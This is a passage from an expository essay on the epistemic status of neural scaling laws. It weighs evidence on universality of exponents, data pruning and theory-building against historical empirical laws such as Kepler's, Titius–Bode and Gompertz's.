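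Ruderman also explained the power law by imagining grey cardboard shapes dropped at random places on a plane, so that some partly cover others. Two pixels are strongly correlated if they lie on the same shape. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, the correlations do too, whatever the shapes represent. This model is a good example of a caricature that explains, though it leaves open why objects appear in such sizes.

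Modern image collections share a similar pattern. Batterman and Woodward report measurements by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection, whose spectra all follow a power law over a long range. Batterman and Woodward call this a universality class, but nobody has shown that the differences among the collections are irrelevant, as Batterman requires in physics. The shared spectrum is also not enough for a network to distinguish cats from dogs. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must learn correlations among three or more pixels to do that, and they show that correlations among three can begin to separate handwritten sevens from fours.

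Their work supports the claim that image statistics are robust. It would support a claim about scaling exponents only if combined with a theory that connects the spectrum to the loss.

### The case that exponents belong to the data

Some researchers think scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets. They argue that natural data are like a fractal, with a few large patterns and ever more small ones. A network learns the large patterns first, and a bigger network or longer training captures more of the small ones. Because the patterns are in the data, any sufficiently expressive network should show the same kind of curve. On this view, a network's design still affects the coefficients, and a poorly designed network may not follow a power law at all.

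A short calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose that a network which has learned n patterns has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α), as in the spectral and quantization models, and that it learns n = c·N^s patterns with N parameters. Its reducible loss is then proportional to

c^(−α)·N^(−α·s)

If s is 1 for every network design, the design affects only the coefficient. With α = 0.35, for example, a network that learns twice as many patterns per parameter has a reducible loss 22 per cent lower at every size, with the same slope. But if s depends on the design, so does the exponent. We cannot tell from the spectrum of the data whether it does, because s describes how networks use their parameters.

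The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues support the claim that the exponents depend on the data, but they do not show that the exponents would be the same for every network design.

### Renormalizing a neural network

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, attempt the demonstration for a simplified class of networks. They start with networks so wide that the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and assume that both the spectrum and the function to be learned have power-law form. They then add a small term that can represent either the effect of finite width or a different measure of error. Instead of using blocks of arrows, they remove the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues, which a network learns last, and rescale the rest.

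Suppose the kth eigenvalue falls as k^(−(1+α)) and the squared strength of the kth pattern in the target falls as k^(−(1+t)). With P training examples, the network learns the patterns up to a threshold that grows as P^(1/(1+α)). Without the extra term, the loss has two main parts, proportional to P^(−t/(1+α)) and P^(−α/(1+α)). The extra term adds corrections that fall faster, so two networks that differ in this term become more alike as P grows.

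In the numerical example, α = 0.2 and t = 0.3. The slowest part of the loss falls as P^(−1/6), while the slowest correction falls as P^(−1/3). The correction therefore shrinks relative to the slowest part as P^(−1/6), so reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times as much data. Over the range a researcher could measure, the two networks would appear to have different exponents. Different measured exponents are therefore weak evidence against a shared limit, though anyone who defends universality this way must say how much data the limit requires.

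The limiting exponents that Peraza Coppola and colleagues establish still depend on α and t, and α depends on the network as well as the data, so their result is narrower than a universal exponent. They use squared error and describe the loss they plot as an expected training loss. Their fixed point becomes unstable when t is negative. This is in line with earlier work on two-layer linear networks, where learning features changed the exponent for training time for negative t.

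Some treatments of magnets begin with an energy formula that already omits most microscopic detail. In his reply to the philosopher Alexander Franklin, Batterman objects that these treatments assume the universality they should explain, unless someone separately justifies the formula. A theory that begins with very wide networks and a power-law spectrum needs the same kind of justification for its starting assumptions. The researchers acknowledge the related difficulty that nobody has a precise notion of scale for data or models, whereas in a magnet it is obvious which arrows are neighbours.

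### One class for language models

Liu and Gore make the boldest claim of shared exponents, proposing that their exponents for training time, width and depth hold across current language models. These models would then form one universality class, and changes in data or design would change the coefficients but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

When developers choose the best shape of network and the best split of compute C between size and data, the hypothesis gives

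L = L₀ + c·C^(−1/6)

The new evidence comes from Farseer, a family of language models that another team designed and trained independently. Liu and Gore found that its losses agree well with exponents of 1/3 for size and data and 1/6 for compute. Because Farseer's width and depth always grow in proportion, its models cannot test the separate laws for width and depth.

Liu and Gore fix the exponents in advance, as in their fits to Hoffmann's runs, so the irreducible loss can hide a good deal of error in them. They count both data exponents reported for Hoffmann's runs, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3, but halving the data-limited part of the loss takes about 12 times the data with an exponent of 0.28 and 6.5 times with 0.37. Physicists distinguished fluids from superfluid helium by a much smaller difference in exponents.

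Evidence on optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights, supports the hypothesis. Liu and Gore cite work on Muon, a recent optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor over the standard one, Adam, with a similar exponent. The evidence on depth is less settled. In their simplified network, the loss falls as the inverse of depth if the layers reduce errors independently, but as the inverse cube if the layers act as small steps of one smooth process. Measurements on current models fit the inverse better. A design in which the layers worked together differently could therefore have a different exponent, and Liu and Gore hope to find better classes.

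### Choosing the data

Developers can also try to change the exponent by selecting examples. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that error falls slowly under a power law because most new examples teach a network little. Suppose a network must find an unknown boundary on a line from points labelled "left" or "right". A thousand random points narrow the boundary down to about 0.2 per cent of the line, but the nearest point on each side would narrow it down just as far without the other 998.

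Sorscher and colleagues analysed a simple network learning to imitate another, and found that error could in theory fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if the examples were ranked well. It was best to keep the hard examples when data were plentiful and the easy ones when data were scarce. In experiments with image classifiers, error fell faster than a power law over part of the range. They also devised a ranking that needs no labels, and used it to discard 20 per cent of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy.

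Discarding a fixed share of the training examples does not change the exponent. If M random examples give a reducible loss of a·M^(−b), and a selected tenth of them would give the same loss, then K kept examples give a·(10K)^(−b), which is lower but has the same exponent. To change the exponent, the share discarded must grow with the pool. If √M selected examples were enough, the loss would be a·K^(−2b), which doubles the exponent. The loss would still fall as M^(−b) in the number of examples collected, so the exponent also depends on whether one counts the examples collected or only those kept.

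Later work found it hard to change the exponent by pruning data. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, showed that methods which rank examples by a score tend to do worse than random selection when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less. Pruning this heavily distorts the sample, but changing the exponent requires it. Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best filter for models trained on images and captions depends on the compute budget, because a small set of good examples becomes less useful as the network trains on it repeatedly. Pruning is therefore good evidence that a data exponent depends on how people choose the examples, but not yet that developers can escape the power law at large scale.

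### Shared exponents and unshared coefficients

If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents in a scaling fit are shared by a whole class of networks because most details of the networks don't affect them. The coefficients are specific to one recipe, like the two quantities that physicists measure separately for each fluid. A developer could use exponents from someone else's models, but would still have to train some networks to find the coefficients.

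Small exponents make the coefficients very valuable. With an exponent of 1/6 for compute, a recipe that lowers the coefficient by 10 per cent is worth (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9 times the compute. An optimizer that halves the compute needed for any given loss lowers the coefficient by only 11 per cent. The best division between data D and parameters N depends on the coefficients even more sharply:

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

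A 10 per cent fall in the data coefficient c_D reduces the best amount of text per parameter by 27 per cent. The exact shape of the network matters less. For Hoffmann's models, Liu and Gore estimate that the width should be about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent.

If networks have the same exponent whatever text they are trained on, we also cannot use the exponent to tell what they learned from that text. Similarly, the spread of a sum of independent outcomes grows with an exponent of 1/2 whether we add coin tosses or dice rolls. Anything specific to the text would have to appear in the coefficients and the irreducible loss, and fixing the exponents would make estimates of those numbers more reliable only if the fixed values are correct.

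The evidence does not yet justify treating the exponents as the same across networks. In physics, the case for universality rests on measurements of many substances and on a procedure for identifying the relevant features. For language models, such a procedure exists only for simplified networks. Researchers can still make similar measurements by changing one detail at a time, such as the optimizer, the depth or the proportion of computer code in the training data, and refitting the exponent and the irreducible loss for each version. Until they do, an exponent from one training recipe is a reasonable first guess for another, but it can't be assumed to stay the same.

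## Judging between "mere curve fit" and "most reliable knowledge"

Neural scaling laws do not look much like the famous laws of physics, because researchers may have to remeasure the exponent for every training recipe. People who know the same evidence have reached four different verdicts on how much this matters.

### Four verdicts

The harshest verdict is that neural scaling laws are mere curve fits. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) describes the law of Kaplan and colleagues as an interesting heuristic that became prominent because people misinterpreted it. Bui's larger claim is that today's neural networks cannot become generally intelligent at any scale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the laws "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" in *a new ai scaling law shell game*, a post from late 2024.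 He repeated the point in a September 2025 New York Times essay, quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2025), where he wrote that scaling laws are not laws of the universe like gravity but hypotheses based on historical trends.

Other researchers regard the scaling laws as phenomenological and still in need of a theory. Kaplan and colleagues took this view in 2020, when they hoped for "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". Thermodynamics relates heat, pressure and temperature without reference to molecules, and statistical mechanics derives those relations from the behaviour of molecules. Simon and colleagues have since defended this view most fully.

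One can also hold that a scaling law deserves trust without any theory. This extends Cartwright's view of phenomenological laws to neural networks, which she was not writing about. Developers act on something like this view whenever they commit a computing budget based on a fit. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Nguyen (2026) observes that careful testing in AI substitutes for prior understanding, whereas in a field such as aeronautics it works within well-understood theory.

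On the most optimistic view, theorists have already partly explained the laws. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes them as "statistical inevitabilities of learning from heavy-tailed data", meaning data in which rare patterns together make up a large share of the whole. In this account, a network learns patterns in order of rank up to a cut-off set by its resources, and the data determine the exponent.

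All four groups agree that the laws are empirical. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said during the debate of late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws", as quoted on the blog New Savanna. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and welcomed some scepticism. On OpenAI's page for the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues, who include Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, call the laws "empirical". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Marcus's description is therefore right, but the people who rely on the laws would accept it too.

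Lavie and colleagues make the critics' case in a more measured way. They point out that physical laws have centuries of precise experiments behind them, and that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal. An exponent can change if someone pre-processes the data differently, or if a network learns new features instead of keeping its initial ones. They still think scaling laws matter for choosing data, network designs and compute.

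The critics object that researchers choose the formula, that each law holds only within limits, and that nobody knows why it holds. Any one of these objections could be true without the others.

### Researchers choose the formula

Anyone who fits a scaling law has to decide which runs to include, which formula to use and how to search for its parameters. These choices can change the conclusion, as the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann showed. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) links the problem to the Rashomon effect in statistics, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. Even a search from many starting points cannot rule out a better fit, or a very different one that is nearly as good.

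The paper proposes a method that computes a lower and an upper limit on the standard power-law formula's fitting error across a whole range of parameter values at once. If the lower limit for a range is higher than the error of an existing fit, researchers can discard that range without searching it. Repeating this would leave only the values that the data allow. A critic could then say how ambiguous a particular fit is, instead of complaining in general that somebody chose it.

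A related objection is that scaling laws look like laws only on logarithmic axes. Kepler's third law also gives a straight line only on logarithmic axes, because it makes a planet's period proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power 3/2. Boyle's law is also a power law, with an exponent of −1. The choice of axes does not change a formula's predictions. The objection is sound only when someone offers the straightness of a short line as evidence for a law.

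Choosing a formula to fit the data is a normal part of finding an empirical law, and the formula should then be tested on cases not used to choose it. A few fits have passed such a test, including the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss. But Caballero and colleagues found that their broken power law generally predicted results for larger training sets better than a power law with a constant did. The objection that a formula was chosen to fit the data therefore counts heavily against the many fits that nobody has tested this way, and less against the general shape of the curve. It also counts against the exponents, because fits with different exponents can predict nearly the same losses.

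### How far the laws reach

Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few frameworks in deep learning that let researchers extrapolate, because they have held over many orders of magnitude. He compares them with gravity, which acts on the Moon as it does on objects at the Earth's surface, but adds that the exact form of scaling laws is still being revised.

Newton could test the inverse-square law by comparing the Moon with a falling apple. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are, so if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the apple's rate. That is 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration calculated from the Moon's orbit. No scaling fit has passed a comparable test. The exponent for one kind of data can't be used for another, as Barkeshli and colleagues showed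 in experiments with text and random walks.

But the law of gravity is an unusually high standard. Hooke's law, under which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, fails when the force is too great, and Ohm's law does not hold for a diode. An engineer has to measure the stiffness of each spring and the resistance of each kind of wire. Scaling fits resemble these laws more than they resemble the law of gravity, and people don't usually call Hooke's law a mere curve fit.

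Unlike the limits of Hooke's law, however, those of scaling fits are mostly not well known. Kaplan and colleagues found one limit by comparing their own formulas. In their compute law, the loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.05). Their rule for dividing up the compute let the amount of text D grow only as C^0.26, and in their data law the loss fell as D^(−0.095), so the data law allowed the loss to fall only as about C^(−0.025). At some scale, the compute law would therefore predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of about 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in the scale, and concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point.

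Training runs soon reached that region. Chinchilla took about 6,800 petaflop-days in 2022 by the formula 6ND, and later runs have used far more. They avoided the contradiction because Hoffmann and colleagues had replaced the rule with one in which the amount of text grows about as fast as the network. The laws of 2020 failed as a guide to larger training runs, but researchers replaced them with new fits of much the same kind. A critic can fairly reply that a form that survives because people keep revising its numbers is a weaker regularity than one whose numbers stay fixed.

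### The claim that scaling had stopped

In his late 2024 post, Marcus wrote that much of the field was quietly admitting that recent, unreleased models were less powerful than the laws had predicted. He said the law for training was no longer really holding and its supporters were now adding two more, one for the further training that follows initial training and one for the compute a model uses on each problem. He thought these were empirical generalisations like the first.

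Later events do not support the claim that the loss had departed from the curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, improved as the scaling laws predict. OpenAI discontinued it anyway, and the report takes this as a sign that more scaling may not bring a proportionate economic return.

A model can follow a scaling law exactly and still disappoint its users, because the law predicts only a modest improvement even from an expensive model. In the re-fit of Hoffmann's runs, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, and for a large model that third is a small part of the total loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already remarked that power laws imply diminishing returns.

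Models have also become much more capable since 2024. Nguyen writes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems but still make mistakes such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. These gains do not confirm the fits, because developers also train models further after the initial stage and let them compute for longer before they answer. A fit for test loss does not cover either of these changes.

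In the 2025 essay, Marcus mainly criticized the idea that more data and hardware would eventually produce general intelligence, which he called a "speculative and unproven hypothesis." Someone can reject that hypothesis and still accept every scaling fit, because the fits contain no term for intelligence. Bui's argument concerns what networks could become at any scale, so even if it succeeded, it would not show that a fitted loss curve is wrong.

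### Laws whose cause is unknown

The complaint that nobody knows the cause is correct, as Simon and colleagues admit. But the same was true of Newton's law of gravity, Marcus's preferred example of a real law. Newton wrote in 1713 that he had been unable to discover the cause of gravity, and physicists relied on his law for two centuries before Einstein offered a deeper account. Not knowing the cause of a regularity is a reason to keep looking, but it is little evidence about whether the regularity is real.

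Theorists have made some progress, which is why *Effective Frontiers* can claim that the mystery is over. But its argument starts from a power law in the data, so the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues count against it, as they do against similar derivations. The paper also treats the structure of the data and the bias of the training algorithm as constants, a limitation it acknowledges. It suggests that developers could improve the exponents by discarding some data or reordering the training examples, which would mean that the exponents are not inevitable.

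Nguyen cautions that several explanations can often account for the same behaviour of a network, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the result. A correct law can also be derived from a wrong picture. In 1900 Paul Drude derived Ohm's law by treating the electrons in a metal as gas particles that collide with the atoms. The same picture implied that electrons would add about a hundred times as much to a metal's heat capacity as they actually do, and physicists later had to replace much of that picture.

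The claim that the scaling fits are partly explained is strongest for the data exponent, which Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from measurements of two texts. It is weaker for the size and compute exponents, for which no comparable prediction exists. The evidence therefore supports the critics on this complaint, though the gap in explanation is smaller than it was in 2020.

### The case for a learning mechanics

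Simon and colleagues expect theorists to close the gap. They think a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, has begun to emerge. Mechanics is the study of how forces move objects, and during training the gradients act as forces that move a network through the space of its possible weights. Like the theory of gases, learning mechanics would mostly describe totals and averages instead of individual weights. It would predict typical behaviour, whereas classical learning theory tries to prove worst-case guarantees.

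They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep networks without any nonlinear units.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth grows without limit.
- Some measurable quantities follow simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws.
- Theorists can work out how certain training settings should change with network size.
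- Networks that differ in design often end up alike. Image generators of different designs, for example, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Work on training settings already matters for scaling fits because a badly chosen learning rate can distort them. Theorists studying very wide networks found a way to rescale weights and learning rates that keeps the best base learning rate nearly constant as a network gets wider. A developer can therefore choose the rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Lavie and colleagues caution that the method does not always find the best settings.

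The most encouraging precedent is an empirical law that theorists have partly explained. It concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss at the current weights in the direction where it curves most. When researchers train a network on all the data at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value.

The limit of 2/η comes from how training behaves on a bowl-shaped loss, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, with λ the sharpness. If η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If λ rises to 210, the factor is −1.1, and the weights swing further out with every step. The behaviour changes at λ = 200, which is 2/η. The loss of a real network is not exactly bowl-shaped, and theorists found that the growing swings push the weights towards regions where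 the loss curves less. This explains why the sharpness stays near the limit instead of passing it. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks rises to the limit.

Scaling laws have no equivalent of 2/η. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, although they cite Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress. They regard such a prediction as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. They also remark that the exponents do not appear to be the simple fractions that elementary dimensional arguments might suggest. Liu and Gore, whose exponents are 1/3 and 1/6, disagree. Part of this dispute is about fitting. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues do not look like simple fractions, whereas the re-fits of Hoffmann's runs include an irreducible loss and give exponents close to 1/3.

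Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A good scaling fit is mathematical, predictive and useful. It is not fundamental, because it does not follow from the training rule, and it is not comprehensive, because it describes only the final loss.

Simon and colleagues also describe a conjecture that would make a power law in network size unsurprising. Many theorists suspect that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere. A larger network would then be like a finer grid, and since errors in grid calculations usually fall as a power of the spacing, one would expect the loss to behave similarly. But Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the conjecture precise or proved it. Their discussion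 suggests that the simplest version fails, because a network that becomes infinitely large while the data stay fixed can fit its training data perfectly and no longer shows the scaling behaviour. Theorists would have to let the network and the data grow together.

The comparison with thermodynamics also has a weak point. Kaplan and colleagues likened their relations to the ideal gas law because the loss hardly depended on the shape of the network. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But with an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 1.8 times the compute (1.03^20). When the loss changes so slowly with scale, almost any detail of the network will seem unimportant if judged by the loss. The gas law also has one constant for every dilute gas, whereas each scaling fit has its own coefficients.

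The analogy is more useful for describing what a theory should add. Statistical mechanics did more than rederive the gas law. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, and his corrected formula showed roughly where the simple law fails. Kaplan and colleagues likewise hoped for a theory that would give more precise predictions and a systematic understanding of the limits of scaling laws.

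### The laws missing from the list

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others, many of which scientists discovered as regularities and understood only later. They conclude that deep learning will probably continue to yield empirical laws, and that the predictability of test loss strongly suggests a simple explanation remains to be found. They also answer the objection that a theory would have appeared by now if one were possible, partly by arguing that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

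The history is accurate, but it lists only successes. It shows that many good theories began with an empirical law. To judge the prospects of a new empirical law, one needs to know what fraction of such laws scientists later explained. If they had explained ten, the list would contain those ten whether they had fitted a hundred formulas or a thousand.

Kepler produced both a fit that lasted, his third law, and one that failed. In 1596, long before the third law, he proposed that the distances of the planets followed from fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, between their orbits. The scheme matched the distances fairly well and required exactly six planets, the number then known, so it had no place for Uranus when that planet was discovered.

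Uranus at first seemed to confirm a different formula. In the 18th century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3·2^n

Here n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. (Mercury needs an exception, in which the second term disappears.) Astronomers then found two bodies close to where the rule put them, and a third that was nowhere near. Kepler's third law, which gives a body's period from its distance, succeeded in all three cases:

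| Body | Year of discovery | Distance by the Titius–Bode rule | Actual distance | Period by Kepler's third law, in years | Actual period, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84 | 84 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 165 | 165 |

The Titius–Bode rule should worry defenders of scaling laws. This simple fitted formula with a constant term passed two tests on cases that nobody had used to devise it, then missed Neptune by 29 per cent. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss is good evidence, but it is one success of the same general kind.

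Even before Newton explained Kepler's third law, there was more reason to trust it than there would have been to trust the Titius–Bode rule, because astronomers had found that it also held for Jupiter's moons. Callisto is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io and takes about 9.4 times as long to orbit, and 4.46^(3/2) is about 9.4. The coefficient for Jupiter differs from the one for the Sun, but the exponent is the same. Neural scaling laws have passed this test only for their general form, which appears in text, images and speech. Liu and Gore claim that language models also share exponents, but the experiments that would settle this have not been done.

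Anyone with enough computers can test a scaling fit by training another network with twice the data, whereas Titius and Bode had six planets and could not make more. Nadella's comparison with Moore's law therefore understates how easily scaling laws can be tested. Moore's law is a trend over time, and it lasted partly because chip companies planned their work to keep up with it. A scaling fit relates quantities that an experimenter can set, so other teams can check it without waiting for the industry's next product.

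Some empirical laws continue to hold without an agreed theory to explain them. Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that the risk of death for adults rises exponentially with age. In modern populations it doubles roughly every eight years, so an 80-year-old is about 32 times as likely to die within a year as a 40-year-old. Biologists have proposed many explanations over two centuries without settling on one. Gompertz's law is also a reason to doubt that predictability implies a simple explanation. Death rates are predictable in large populations partly because they average over many separate causes, and test loss is likewise an average over many separate predictions.

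### Trust with and without a theory

Insurers have used mortality formulas like Gompertz's for generations without waiting for biologists to explain them, as Cartwright's view of phenomenological laws would recommend. It is reasonable to treat a scaling fit the same way if it was fitted with care and is used for similar networks within the range of the measurements. "Mere curve fit" is therefore the wrong verdict for the best fits, and demanding a derivation first would rule out a great deal of sound engineering.

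Insurers, however, apply Gompertz's formula to ages at which they have records of millions of deaths, and it is least certain for the very old, where records are scarce. Developers mostly want a scaling law for their next network, which is larger than any they have trained, so the lack of a theory matters in practice.

A theory could help predict when a scaling fit will fail, as engineers can already do for the flow of water through pipes. Around 1840 Jean Poiseuille found by experiment that the flow through a narrow tube is proportional to the fourth power of its radius, so a tube twice as wide carries 16 times as much. The law fails when the flow becomes turbulent. Engineers can predict when this will happen from a single quantity, the Reynolds number, which combines the width of the pipe with the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid. In an ordinary pipe, the flow is smooth below a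 Reynolds number of about 2,000. Nobody has found such a number for neural networks, so developers discover that a fit has stopped working only by training a network that departs from it.
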